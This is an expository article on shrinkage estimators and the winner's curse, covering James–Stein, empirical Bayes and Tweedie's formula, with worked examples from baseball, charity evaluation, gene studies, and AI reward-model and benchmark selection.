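# Shrinkage estimators for the true quality and safety of the models and outputs that score best

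## Why the top score overstates the item that earned it

A shrinkage estimator is a method for estimating many similar quantities at once, such as the batting averages of the players in a league, the effects of thousands of genes, or the failure rates of a group of AI models. It takes a noisy score for each quantity and moves it part of the way towards a value estimated from the whole group. One reason to do this is that people who compare many scores usually pick the item with the best one, and that score tends to overstate how good the item is.

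AI developers often select by score. They have a language model write several answers to a question and keep the one an automatic grader rates highest. They also rank models by how many test questions each gets right, or by how seldom each gives a harmful answer, and customers and regulators read the top of the ranking first. Researchers in other fields have long studied how far to discount a winner's score, and shrinkage is one of their main methods.

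### Unbiased for every item, biased for the winner

An item's true value is what it would score on average over unlimited relevant data. For a model under a safety test, that is its real failure rate on requests of the kind the test contains. Its score is the estimate that somebody actually has. In the simplest case

score = true value + noise,

where the noise averages zero over repetitions of the test. A score like this is unbiased: repeat the test many times on one item, and the average score settles on the true value.

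*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the best score in a group is biased upward even when each individual score is unbiased. Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019) reprints its examples. Suppose three options are all worth exactly zero. An analyst estimates each one with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation one, then picks the option with the highest estimate. That estimate averages 0.85, but the chosen option is still worth zero, so the analyst should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. If the analyst had named an option in advance, the average disappointment would have been zero.

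Ben-Haim also gives a short proof that, on average, the top score never understates the true value of the item that earned it. Here, the winner is the item with the highest score, and the best item is the one with the highest true value. They may be different items.

1. The winner's true value is at most the best item's true value. So the winner's score minus its own true value is at least the winner's score minus the best item's true value.
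2. The winner's score is at least the best item's score. So that second difference is at least the best item's score minus the best item's true value.
3. This last quantity averages zero, because the scores are unbiased.

The winner's overstatement, the amount by which its score is better than its true value, therefore averages zero or more. This holds whenever the scores are unbiased, whatever the shape of the noise and even if the errors are correlated.

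Smith and Winkler call the effect the optimizer's curse. The older name, winner's curse, comes from auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates a prize is the most likely to win it. In the 1969 sale of oil leases on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids totaled $370 million. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) takes this example from the auction literature. Both names describe the same statistical effect, so "winner's curse" can refer to either.

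### How large the overstatement gets

If n items are equally good and their scores have independent normal noise, the expected overstatement is the noise's standard deviation times m_n, the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. m_n is 0.56 for two items, 0.85 for three, 1.03 for four, 1.54 for ten and 1.77 for sixteen. It then grows slowly, reaching about 3.24 for a thousand items, less than twice the figure for sixteen. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) restates the classical result that m_n stays below the square root of 2 log n and approaches it as n grows. Doubling the noise's standard deviation, however, doubles the overstatement at any n.

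Equally good items are the worst case. When true values differ, the top score more often belongs to an item that really is better, and less of its lead is luck. Smith and Winkler illustrated this with three options whose true values lie at −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with noise of standard deviation one. The disappointment figures they first printed came from a faulty simulation and were much too small. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, replaced them:

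| Gap between neighbouring true values (Δ) | Expected overstatement | Chance of picking the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The original paper had 0.22 in the second row, and copies with that number still circulate. The correction matters in practice because, with a gap of one noise standard deviation, the analyst already chooses the right item about three times in four, but the winning estimate is still too high by more than half a standard deviation.

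For larger groups Arbuzov gives a closed form. Let V be the variance of the errors, and let the reliability λ be the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the scores. If true values and errors are both normal, the winner's expected overstatement is

√(V(1 − λ)) · m_n.

At λ = 0 all items are equally good, and this reduces to the earlier rule. As λ approaches one, the overstatement goes to zero.

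*The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, includes a simulation that allows a rough check of the formula. An imaginary evaluator compares 30 charitable programmes whose true effects, in lives saved per million dollars, have mean zero and standard deviation 100. The evaluator's estimates carry noise of standard deviation 50. Over ten thousand runs, the top estimate was typically about 50 lives too high. The formula gives 46, since the reliability is 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.8 and m_30 is 2.04. If the programmes had all been equally good, the same noise would have produced an overstatement of 102.

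These figures assume that the errors in the estimates are independent. Smith and Winkler consider two equally good options whose estimates are each equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the analyst picks an option with a high estimate. If the errors always move together, the chance is 50% and there is no overstatement on average. Models that take the same test share its easy and hard questions, so their errors are usually correlated to some degree, and the independent formula will tend to exaggerate the overstatement.

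The other is equal noise. titotal ran a second version in which half the programmes were no better on average but had four times as much noise in their estimates. When the evaluator simply took the higher of the two groups' top estimates, the noisy group won 93% of the time, and most of those choices were wrong. A ranking that mixes thoroughly tested items with barely tested ones will tend to have the barely tested ones at the top. (They crowd the bottom as well, where fewer people look.)

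### Regression to the mean, priors and posterior means

If one programme in the first simulation gets an estimate of 250 lives, its true value could be 250 with no noise, 200 with 50 of good luck, or 150 with 100 of good luck.

In this group, true values near 200 are about three times as common as true values near 250, and noise of +50 is about 0.6 times as likely as noise near zero. Multiplying these ratios shows that the second explanation (a true value of 200 and noise of +50) is nearly twice as likely as the first (a true value of 250 and no noise). For the third explanation, true values near 150 are about 7.4 times as common as those near 250, but noise of +100 is only 0.14 times as likely as none. So 150 and 250 are equally plausible, and 200 is more plausible than either. The average true value of programmes that score 250 is exactly 200.

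The prior is the distribution of true values in the comparison group. The posterior mean is the average true value of an item given its score and the prior. Here the posterior mean is 0.8 times as far from the group mean as the score is, where 0.8 is the reliability. Multiplying the distance by the reliability in this way is the simplest form of linear shrinkage.

A fresh evaluation of the same programme, with new noise, would also average 200. This is regression to the mean, which Francis Galton described in the 1880s in the heights of parents and their children. Items chosen for an extreme first measurement tend to be less extreme on the second, even if the items themselves haven't changed. A developer who retrains the worst-scoring model of a batch and tests it again will usually see a better score even if the retraining did nothing.

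An unbiased score can still need an adjustment. Unbiasedness describes how scores behave when the true value is fixed and the noise varies, but a decision maker knows the score and has to estimate the true value. Smith and Winkler call this a matter of proper conditioning, in a passage that a reader quotes in the discussion under Muehlhauser (2011), *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. They recommend computing posterior means first and then choosing among those.

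Shrinkage needs a prior, which was known in the simulation. Empirical Bayes estimates the prior from the scores themselves and then computes posterior means. In the example, an evaluator with enough programmes would see estimates with a standard deviation of about 112, or a variance of about 12,500. If the evaluator knows that the noise has a standard deviation of 50, the variance left for true values is 12,500 − 2,500 = 10,000, a standard deviation of 100. The reliability is then 10,000 / 12,500 = 0.8.

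The weak point is the assumption that the evaluator knows both the spread of true quality and the spread of the noise. titotal objects that people observe only the mixture of the two, which seems a fair complaint about charities. A test with many separate questions is easier because the analyst can calculate the noise. If a model fails 10% of 500 independently drawn prompts, elementary sampling theory gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points for that score.

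### Noise and systematic error

Part of the gap between score and true value is systematic error, which more data of the same kind does not reduce. For example, a test may contain a kind of question that one developer happened to train on, or a grader may give long answers higher scores.

Picking the highest score favours both sorts of error, since an item can reach the top through luck or through a lasting quirk of the grader. titotal notes that bad assumptions and plain arithmetic mistakes are enough to produce the winner's curse. Arbuzov works out a case in which AI judges score 20 equally good models. Each judge has random noise with a standard deviation of 1 and a lasting bias for or against each model with a standard deviation of 0.5, both on a log-odds scale (the logarithm of the odds of success). With one judge, the winner's score is overstated by 2.09. Averaging ten judges with uncorrelated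 biases cuts this to 0.66. If the biases have a correlation of 0.9, ten judges cut it only to 1.07, and adding more judges would not take it below 0.89. Arbuzov chose the parameters for these calculations, and nobody has measured them on a real panel, but with any positive correlation some overstatement would remain however many judges were added.

Shrinkage corrects too little when scores contain systematic error as well as noise, because systematic error that differs between items looks like real variation to anyone who sees only the scores. If the charity evaluator's estimates also contain a systematic error that varies by programme, is unrelated to true value, and has the same standard deviation as the noise, 50, the variance of the scores rises to 15,000. The evaluator subtracts the known noise variance, attributes the remaining 12,500 to true differences, and shrinks an estimate of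 250 to 208. The correct figure is 167. An error that raises every score equally doesn't change which item wins, but shrinkage doesn't remove it, because the error also raises the group average towards which the scores move.

### Two kinds of winner in AI

One kind of scored item is a single output. Developers train a reward model, a program that scores the quality of a response to a prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the usual method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. People compare two responses to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. Developers then take a trained language model, replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, and adjust the model until differences between its scores predict the human choices. Under the standard formula, a one-point lead means a 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. Only differences between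 scores are meaningful, so the scale has no natural zero.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) defines best-of-n sampling as generating n independent responses to a prompt with a language model, scoring each with a reward model, and returning the one with the highest score. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes this as treating the predicted reward as the true one. The curse therefore applies directly, but noise and systematic error are hard to separate here. A typical reward model gives the same response the same score every time, so averaging repeated scores doesn't reduce the error. Yet part of the error comes from the particular human comparisons in the training data and would differ in a second reward model trained on fresh comparisons, while the rest would recur in that model.

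The other kind of winner is the model with the best result on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) or a safety test. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) treats a benchmark's tasks as a random sample from a larger population of tasks. Under that assumption, each model's average is unbiased, but sorting the models by score introduces a bias, which the paper estimates for 14 public benchmarks.

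The best failure rate is the lowest, so it tends to understate the model's true rate. If sixteen models all fail on 10% of harmful requests and each is tested on its own 500 prompts, the lowest observed rate will average about 7.6%, by the normal approximation. A developer could report that figure in good faith. The sixteen rates would vary about as much as expected from noise alone, so an empirical Bayes analyst would estimate their reliability as near zero and move the lowest rate most of the way back up to 10%.

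## Linear shrinkage, from batting averages to unequal samples

In the charity example, we multiplied a score's distance from the group mean by the reliability. Adding the result to the group mean gives the exact posterior mean when true values and noise are both normally distributed.

### The posterior mean for normal true values and normal noise

Call the group mean M, the variance of the true values A and the noise variance σ². An item has true value μ and score z. By Bayes' rule, the probability density of μ given z is proportional to the density of μ in the group times the density of the noise z − μ. Taking logarithms and dropping constants leaves

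−(μ − M)² / 2A − (z − μ)² / 2σ².

This is quadratic in μ, so the posterior distribution is also normal, and its mean lies at the peak. The slope is zero where (μ − M)/A = (z − μ)/σ². Solving for μ gives

posterior mean = M + B(z − M), where B = A / (A + σ²).

B is the reliability. The posterior variance is Bσ², so shrinking cuts the average squared error across the group from σ² to Bσ². If A equals σ², every score moves halfway to the mean and the squared error halves. (The same formula applies to the reward scores of sampled outputs, so far as they meet these assumptions.)

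Shrunk scores vary less than true values do. In titotal's charity simulation, the posterior means would have a standard deviation of about 89, against 100 for the true values. *Empirical Bayes Methods in Labor Economics* (Walters, 2024), a guide for economists who compare schools, employers or hospitals, warns against using a plot of shrunk scores to judge the spread of true values. The estimate of A gives that spread.

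### How James and Stein estimate the reliability

Analysts rarely know A. To see how the data can supply it, set M to 0 and σ² to 1, and let S be the sum of the squares of N scores. The scores have variance A + 1, so S is A + 1 times a chi-square variable with N degrees of freedom. The reciprocal of such a variable averages 1/(N − 2) when N is at least three. It follows that (N − 2)/S averages exactly 1/(A + 1), which is 1 − B. Substituting it into the posterior mean gives the James–Stein estimator:

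estimate = (1 − (N − 2)/S) × score.

If the analyst also has to estimate the group mean, the average score z̄ replaces M, S becomes the sum of squared deviations from z̄, and the formula is

estimate = z̄ + (1 − (N − 3)σ²/S) × (score − z̄).

*Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator*, the opening chapter of a 2010 textbook by the statistician Bradley Efron, calculates how much the error grows when A is unknown. In the simple case, the average error exceeds that of the true posterior mean by a fraction 2/(N·A), which is 20% for ten items and A = 1.

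Willard James and Charles Stein derived the formula in 1961 without assuming any prior distribution, normal or otherwise, for the true values. They proved that if there are three or more fixed true values and the scores have independent normal noise with the same known variance, the James–Stein estimates have a lower expected total squared error than the raw scores, whatever the true values are. When the group mean is also estimated, the theorem requires at least four items.

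The proof in Efron's textbook is short. For any estimate m of μ,

(m − μ)² = (z − m)² − (z − μ)² + 2(m − μ)(z − μ).

Sum this over the N items and average over the noise. The second term contributes −N. The third is twice the covariance of each estimate with its own score, and for normal noise that covariance equals the average rate at which the estimate changes as the score changes. With the James–Stein formula put in, the first term becomes the average of (N − 2)²/S, and the third becomes 2N minus twice that average. The total error is therefore

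N − average of (N − 2)²/S,

while the raw scores have a total error of N. No step uses a prior.

The estimator reduces error more when the true values lie closer to the point towards which it moves the scores. If eighteen true values all equal that point, the total error is 2 instead of 18. If they typically lie three noise standard deviations away, the bound in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) guarantees only a fall from 18 to 16.6. Efron and Morris also recommend capping the fraction (N − 2)/S at one, which lowers the expected error further. Without the cap, the fraction can exceed one when the scores happen to lie very close together, and the formula then moves each score past the target.

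The formula changes the scores only when there are at least three items, because N − 2 is zero for two. *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, by Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, gives a more visual explanation, taken from the statistician Stephen Stigler. When each item's true value is plotted against its score, one straight line best predicts scores from true values, and a different, flatter line best predicts true values from scores. Using raw scores as estimates of true values amounts to using the first line instead of the second. With only two points, both lines run through both points, so they coincide and there is nothing to correct. The picture is a heuristic, and its minimum number of items is one too low. Its lines can take any height, which corresponds to shrinking towards an estimated group mean, and the theorem requires four items for that, not three.

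Looking back after six decades in *Machine learning and the James–Stein estimator*, Efron (2023) calls the word "always" the shocking part of the James–Stein guarantee, because statisticians had relied on raw estimates for two centuries. Most later empirical Bayes methods lack that guarantee, which Efron thinks is a fair trade for their wider scope. The guarantee also covers only the total error over all the items, whereas an analyst who has just picked the top one cares about the error for that item.

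### Eighteen batters in 1970

Many statisticians doubted that the theorem mattered in practice. John Tukey told a 1972 meeting that shrinkage would reduce error by no more than ten percent. Efron and Morris responded with an example from baseball, where a player's batting average is hits divided by at-bats (official attempts). They used players' averages over their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict their averages over the rest of it.

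They included Roberto Clemente of Pittsburgh, an exceptional hitter in earlier seasons, because an extreme true value should be hard for the method to estimate. Clemente had 45 at-bats by April 26. The other 17 players were all those the *New York Times* listed with exactly 45 at-bats on that date or a week later. Equal at-bats made the noise in the averages roughly equal, and a standard transformation of the averages made it more nearly so.

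The estimate of 1 − B was 0.791, so each transformed score kept 0.209 of its distance from the group mean. Measured against the rest of the season, the raw scores had a total squared error of 17.56 and the shrunk scores 5.01, a 3.5-fold reduction. Shrinkage brought the estimate closer for 15 of the 18 players, but not for Clemente and two others.

Efron's textbook repeats the exercise on the untransformed averages and gets almost the same result, with shrinkage leaving 0.28 of the raw squared error. In its figures, the typical (root-mean-square) error falls from about .065 to about .034. These are the six players with the best early averages:

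| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunk estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | .400 | .294 | .346 |
| F. Robinson | .378 | .289 | .298 |
| F. Howard | .356 | .285 | .276 |
| Johnstone | .333 | .280 | .222 |
| Berry | .311 | .275 | .273 |
| Spencer | .311 | .275 | .270 |
| Average of the six | .348 | .283 | .281 |

The leaders' early batting averages were too high by a mean of .067, and shrinkage removed nearly all of that error. But for Clemente, who had the highest early average, shrinkage replaced an estimate that was .054 too high with one that was .052 too low.

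The rest-of-season averages are noisy, since some players batted only 70 or 138 more times. Efron and Morris point out that this noise adds equally to the errors of both methods, so the comparison understates the advantage of shrinking. But eighteen players are a small sample, and they had chosen one of them for being unusual.

### When the group gains and one item loses

Clemente's case illustrates the oldest objection to these estimators. Take an item whose true value lies a distance d from the group mean. Its expected squared error after shrinking is

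B²σ² + (1 − B)²d²,

where the first part is the noise that remains and the second is the bias from pulling the item towards the others. Without shrinking, the error would be σ². A little algebra shows that shrinking hurts the item once d exceeds √(2A + σ²). If A equals σ² and true values are normal, about 8% of items lie that far out.

A simulation in *Empirical Bayes and the James–Stein Estimator* has ten items, nine with true values between −0.81 and 1.89 and one at 4.00. Over a thousand runs, the James–Stein estimates had a total squared error of 8.13, compared with 10.12 for the raw scores. Shrinkage reduced the squared error for all nine ordinary items but nearly doubled it for the outlier, from 1.08 to 2.04. According to Efron and Morris, shrinking N items can multiply one item's expected error by up to about N/4, which is more than four for eighteen players.

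This matters when choosing a winner, because an exceptional item is likely to end up on top. If the true values follow the assumed prior, lucky ordinary items offset the exceptional ones, and the posterior mean is right on average for items with a given high score. But a group with one Clemente and seventeen average players doesn't fit a normal prior very well.

Efron and Morris respond by limiting how far any score may move. In the textbook version, no estimate may be more than one noise standard deviation (.066 here) from the raw score. Clemente's estimate then becomes .334, much closer to his later average of .346, and the rule loses only about a tenth of the expected reduction in error. A tighter limit in the 1975 paper keeps 80% of that reduction and lowers the worst-case error for a single player from 4.60 to 1.52 times the error of the raw score.

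On the actual 1970 data, the looser limit raised the overall improvement from 3.5-fold to 3.9-fold, while the tighter one lowered it to 3.0-fold. But a limit restricts how far an estimate can move from the original score, whether that score was deserved or just unlucky. Thurman Munson hit .178 early and .316 afterwards, so his estimate should have been far above his early average. His error was the largest of the eighteen even without a limit, and it grew each time the limit was tightened. An analyst has to decide how much to protect possible outliers before knowing who they are, and eighteen scores are too few to determine the right amount.

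### The version for counts

Batting averages and failure rates come from counts, and for counts there is an equally simple formula that skips the normal approximation. Suppose an item has x successes in N attempts. For the prior, use a beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions on the range from 0 to 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its density at a success rate p is proportional to p^(a−1) × (1 − p)^(b−1). The probability of the observed counts is proportional to p^x × (1 − p)^(N−x). Multiplying the two adds the exponents, so the posterior is again a beta distribution, now with parameters x + a and N − x + b. Its mean is

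(x + a) / (N + a + b).

So a and b act like a successes and b failures credited to every item before the test. Their ratio sets the group mean, a/(a + b), and their sum sets how strongly each estimate is pulled toward that mean. The formula is also linear shrinkage, because it is a weighted average of the item's own success rate, with weight N/(N + a + b), and the group mean, with the remaining weight, so the estimate for an item with a + b attempts is halfway between the two.

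The method of moments chooses a and b so that the beta distribution has the same mean and variance as the data. The University of Chicago's *Stats Bootcamp Day 7* (2017) does this for a filtered set of career batting averages with mean .2586 and variance .00062, and gets a ≈ 79.8 and b ≈ 228.9. This in effect adds 80 hits in 309 at-bats to every player's record. Players with 1 hit in 2 at-bats, 50 in 100 and 500 in 1,000 all have a raw average of .500, but their estimates are .260, .318 and .443. R-bloggers' *Understanding empirical Bayes estimation (using baseball statistics)* presents the method as an alternative to discarding every player with few attempts, because discarding them wastes information.

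The way such tutorials fit the prior has two problems. First, the observed variance includes noise as well as true differences. A career average over 2,000 at-bats still has a noise variance of about .0001, so .00062 is somewhat too large an estimate of the true variance, and the resulting pull is somewhat too weak. Second, *Empirical Bayes* (2019) fits its prior only to players with at least 500 at-bats. Teams give more at-bats to better hitters, so this prior is probably too high for players with short records, whose estimates depend on it most.

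### Unequal samples can change the winner

If every score has the same noise, linear shrinkage never changes the order, because it multiplies all distances from the mean by the same number. Clemente is still first, but his estimate drops to .294.

When noise differs between items, each item has its own reliability, A/(A + s²), where s is the standard error of that item's score. Suppose a group has a mean batting average of .265 and a prior standard deviation of .03, so that A = .0009. One player hits .400 over 30 at-bats. The noise variance is .265 × .735 / 30 ≈ .0065, the reliability is .12, and the estimate is about .281. Another player hits .350 over 300 at-bats. The noise variance is .00065, the reliability is .58, and the estimate is about .314. The second player probably has the higher true average, despite the lower score. The beta-binomial formula with the same prior mean and variance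 (a ≈ 57, b ≈ 158) gives the same two estimates to within .001.

Efron and Morris found a real case in data on toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities of El Salvador. Each city's score was the proportion by which its infections exceeded or fell short of the number expected for its age distribution. The top city scored .293, but with a standard error of .304. Shrinkage cut its score to .035 and dropped it to twelfth place. The second city's score of .214 had a standard error of only .039, so shrinkage cut it only to .192, and the city moved into first place. The lowest city lost its position in the same way. Unlike with the batters, nobody could check the new order against later data.

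The weights require an estimate of A. The method of moments subtracts the noise variance from the variance of the scores, as in the charity example. When standard errors differ, Walters subtracts the average squared standard error. If the result is negative, analysts set the estimate to zero.

For the eighteen batters, this calculation gives only a rough answer. Their early averages have a variance of about .00485 (dividing by 17), and noise accounts for about .00433 of it. That leaves .00052 for true differences, a reliability of 0.11. The James–Stein formula, which uses N − 3 where this calculation uses N − 1, gives 0.21 from the same data. Both are reasonable estimates, because chance alone shifts the variance of eighteen scores by about a third of its value, which is several times the amount left over for true differences. The raw averages did so badly in 1970 that shrinking with either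 reliability would have easily beaten them, but the data don't precisely determine how much to discount Clemente's average.

### A larger test

*In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages* (Brown, 2008) tested several estimators on the whole 2005 Major League season. It made predictions from the records of the 567 players with at least 11 at-bats in the first three months, then checked them on the 499 of those players who also had at least 11 at-bats in the remaining three. The table gives each estimator's total squared error, after removing the noise in the second-half averages, as a fraction of the error from using raw first-half averages. The second and third columns of figures come from fitting the estimators separately to pitchers, whose job is to throw the ball and who mostly bat poorly, and to everyone else.

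| Estimator | All players | Nonpitchers | Pitchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group mean for every player | 0.852 | 0.378 | 0.127 |
| Linear shrinkage, method of moments | 0.593 | 0.387 | 0.129 |
| Linear shrinkage, maximum likelihood | 0.902 | 0.398 | 0.117 |
| James–Stein | 0.525 | 0.359 | 0.164 |
| Nonparametric empirical Bayes | 0.508 | 0.372 | 0.212 |

The raw averages predicted less accurately than the alternatives in every comparison. Even predicting the overall mean for every player would have been more accurate. With only one month of data the gap was wider, and the overall mean had a quarter of the raw averages' error. Brown calculates that it takes about a season and a half of data for a nonpitcher's own average to predict better than the mean of all nonpitchers, and more than three seasons for pitchers.

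The two linear shrinkage rows use the same formula for the posterior mean and differ only in how they estimate M and A. In the full group, one removed about 40% of the error and the other about 10%. Better hitters get more at-bats, so maximum likelihood gives them more weight. Because their averages lie close together, it estimated that true ability hardly varied and shrank almost everyone to the mean. The usual formula assumes that true values are unrelated to sample sizes, and Walters warns that it can perform poorly when this is false. The formula can also lose the James–Stein guarantee. If enough items have the same standard error, an analyst can restore the guarantee by grouping them into sets of at least three, with equal standard errors within each set, and shrinking each set separately.

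The nonparametric method, which does not assume that true values are normally distributed, ranked first when applied to all players because it partly detected that the weakest hitters were a separate population. When applied to the 81 pitchers alone, it ranked last of the shrinkage methods, probably because it had too little data. Brown's simulations suggest that the order of the better methods could easily change from season to season, and the only certain result was that the raw average was inferior.

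### Which items belong in the comparison group

Brown's results also show that splitting the players into nonpitchers and pitchers reduced error more than any refinement of the estimator. Nonpitchers averaged .255 in the first half of the season and pitchers .153, so pulling both towards a common .240 makes the typical pitcher look like a far better hitter than he is. Predicting each player's group mean instead gives a total error of roughly 0.3, when Brown's figures for the two groups are weighted by their expected raw error. The best method applied to all players together has a total error of 0.508.

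The theorem provides no rule for choosing which quantities to group, and many people find it absurd for this reason. Vassend and colleagues discuss an example from Efron and Morris that adds a nineteenth quantity to the eighteen batters, the share of foreign cars in Chicago. If 40% of sampled cars are foreign, the James–Stein method pulls that figure towards the grand mean of about 27%, and the guarantee of lower expected total error still holds, given normal noise of equal variance. But if the analyst had recorded the 60% of cars that are domestic, the method would have pulled that figure down too, so the two estimates add up to less than 100%. The same problem arises with the batters. If an analyst records Clemente's failures instead of his hits, and leaves the other players as they are, the method shrinks his failure rate of .600 towards the group, which raises his estimated batting average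 above his raw .400.

Walters argues that an economist has no reason to shrink the return to schooling and the elasticity of labor supply towards each other, because nobody faces a decision in which the sum of those two errors matters. This is a good argument, but it rules out only the obviously unsuitable cases. A manager might well care about the total error over the batting averages of pitchers and nonpitchers, which are in the same units, but pooling the two groups was still a bad idea.

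A more useful test is whether the analyst knows something, before looking at the scores, that makes one item likely to be better than another. If so, the prior should include that knowledge, either by splitting the group or by shrinking each score towards a prediction based on what is known about the item. Efron's textbook uses a prediction based on age for kidney function, which declines with age, in 157 healthy volunteers. The only 55-year-old scored −0.01, while the regression line at that age is −1.46. The James–Stein formula for a fitted line, with N − 4 in place of N − 3, keeps about 70% of the distance between the two and gives an estimate of −0.45. Shrinking towards the average of all ages would have raised the estimate for a typical older person, as if the low score were due to chance rather than age.

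Every split leaves fewer items from which to estimate M and A, and an analyst who knows the scores can choose a split that raises a favoured item's estimate. Putting Clemente in a group of star hitters would have raised his estimate, justifiably, because earlier seasons had already shown that he was one. Moving him there only because he hit well in 45 at-bats would have added back some of the noise that shrinkage is meant to remove.

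## Tweedie's formula and the most extreme genes

Linear shrinkage is exact for a normal prior. With other priors, its estimates can be badly wrong for the few items at the top.

### How a normal prior misjudges the top

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the true values follow an exponential distribution with mean 1. Most true values are then close to zero, and the number above any level falls by a factor of about 2.7 each time the level rises by 1. The true values also have a variance of 1, so the reliability is 0.5 and linear shrinkage reduces a score of 5 to 3. The correct posterior mean is 4, so linear shrinkage subtracts twice as much as it should.

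Linear shrinkage can also shrink an extreme score too little. An example in Efron's *Bayes, Oracle Bayes and Empirical Bayes* (2019) has 1,500 true values in two blocks, with 500 between −1.7 and −0.7 and 1,000 between 0.7 and 2.7. If the values are spread evenly within each block, the reliability is 0.68 and linear shrinkage turns a score of 5 into 3.6. But no true value is above 2.7, and the correct estimate is about 2.4.

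A normal prior has only one measure of spread, which comes mostly from the many items in the middle. In the linear formula, that spread determines how common exceptional items are assumed to be, though the middle of a distribution may provide very little information about how common they are.

### The posterior mean from the density of the scores

Tweedie's formula gives the posterior mean for any prior, provided the noise is normal with a known variance σ². If f is the density of all the scores in the comparison group, an item with score z has

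posterior mean = z + σ² × (slope of log f at z).

At the upper end of the distribution, f is falling, so the slope is negative and the formula lowers the score. The correction is larger where scores become rare more quickly.

The derivation takes three steps. Let g be the prior and φ the density of the noise.

1. The density of the scores is f(z) = ∫ g(μ) φ(z − μ) dμ.
2. Differentiating a normal density φ(z − μ) with respect to z multiplies it by (μ − z)/σ². So f′(z) = ∫ g(μ) φ(z − μ) (μ − z)/σ² dμ.
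3. By Bayes' rule, g(μ) φ(z − μ) / f(z) is the posterior density of μ. Dividing step 2 by f(z) therefore gives f′(z)/f(z) = (posterior mean − z)/σ².

The left side of step 3 is the slope of log f, and rearranging gives the formula. Differentiating again shows that the posterior variance is σ² plus σ⁴ times the second derivative of log f.

If the prior is normal with mean M and variance A, the scores are normal with variance A + σ². The slope of their log density is −(z − M)/(A + σ²), so Tweedie's formula gives the linear shrinkage estimate M + B(z − M), where B = A/(A + σ²). In the exponential example, the log density of high scores falls by almost exactly 1 per unit, so a score of 5 becomes 4.

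Herbert Robbins published the formula in 1956 and credited it to the statistician Maurice Tweedie. *Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Estimation on Heterogeneous Data* (Banerjee, Fu and colleagues, 2020) traces it to earlier papers by Dyson in 1926 and Eddington in 1940. Bradley Efron did the most to bring it into modern use. His *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) presents it as a simple way to correct the largest of many estimates.

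### Correcting 6,033 genes

The prior g doesn't appear in the formula, so an analyst needs only f, and the scores are a sample from f. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (Efron, 2014) applies the formula to a study that compared 52 men with prostate cancer to 50 healthy men. The researchers measured the activity of 6,033 genes in each man. For each gene, a statistical test of the difference between the two groups gave a score with a noise standard deviation of 1. A gene equally active in both groups has a true value of zero.

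Efron's procedure has four steps.

1. Divide the range of scores into bins and count the genes in each. Here there were 193 bins, each 0.05 wide.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the counts by Poisson regression, which models the logarithm of the expected count. Efron used a natural spline, a chain of cubic pieces that join smoothly and become straight at both ends.
3. Find the slope of the logarithm of that curve at each score.
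4. Multiply the slope by the noise variance and add the result to the score.

If the curve in step 2 is a quadratic, the procedure gives the James–Stein estimator. The spline is more flexible. It shrinks scores between −2 and 2 almost to zero, since most of the genes probably have nothing to do with the disease, but it reduces the highest score, 5.29 for gene 610, only to 4.09. The James–Stein estimator would keep only 22% of each score and reduce gene 610 to about 1.2, because thousands of inactive genes make the true values look tightly bunched.

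Slightly lower scores shrink more. A score of 3.5 becomes 1.96, even though a single gene with no true difference would score that high by chance only about once in 4,000 tests. About 15% of the genes near 3.5 have no true difference, and the true differences of the rest average about 2.3.

Nobody knows the true value for gene 610, so the evidence that the correction works comes from simulation. Efron first tried it on 5,000 simulated scores and looked at the 100 largest. When the true values follow an exponential distribution, the 100 largest scores lie above about 4.4, and the exact formula subtracts 1 from each. A later version of the experiment drew 100 data sets of 1,000 scores from the same distribution and kept the 20 highest in each. Before correction, these scores overstated the true values by about one standard deviation of the noise. The correction centred the errors on zero without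 increasing their spread.

This was a rather favourable test. The logarithm of an exponential density is a straight line, and a natural spline is also straight at its ends, so the fitted curve had the right shape in the region that mattered.

### Modelling the scores or modelling the true values

Efron calls this approach f-modelling, because the analyst fits a curve to the scores without estimating a prior. In g-modelling, the analyst estimates the prior by choosing a flexible family of priors, computing the density of noisy scores each prior would produce, and keeping the prior that makes the observed scores most probable. Bayes' rule then gives the posterior means.

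Fitting a curve to the scores is easier than modeling the prior, because the scores are visible, but the curve is much less useful for estimating anything other than the posterior mean. In one of Efron's examples, an analyst wants a standard error of 10% of the estimate for an item with a score of 2.5. With unsmoothed counts, this takes about 1,900 scores for the posterior mean and 187 million for the probability that the true value is zero or less. Smoothing reduces these numbers to roughly 200 and 150,000. The chance that a model's true failure rate exceeds a legal limit is also a probability about a true value, so anyone estimating it will need to model the prior.

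The two approaches often agree on posterior means. Efron found that both gave nearly the same curve for the prostate genes. However, the prior in that comparison allowed only true values from −3 to 3, so it could not have produced an estimate of 4.09 for gene 610, whatever the data.

In the two-block example, Efron ran 100 simulations with 1,500 scores each. The average squared error is 1 for the raw scores and about 0.68 for linear shrinkage. Modelling the scores reduced it to 0.581, and modelling the prior reduced it to 0.571. An analyst who knew the true distribution would have reached 0.563, which is 0.0184 lower than modelling the scores and 0.0082 lower than modelling the prior.

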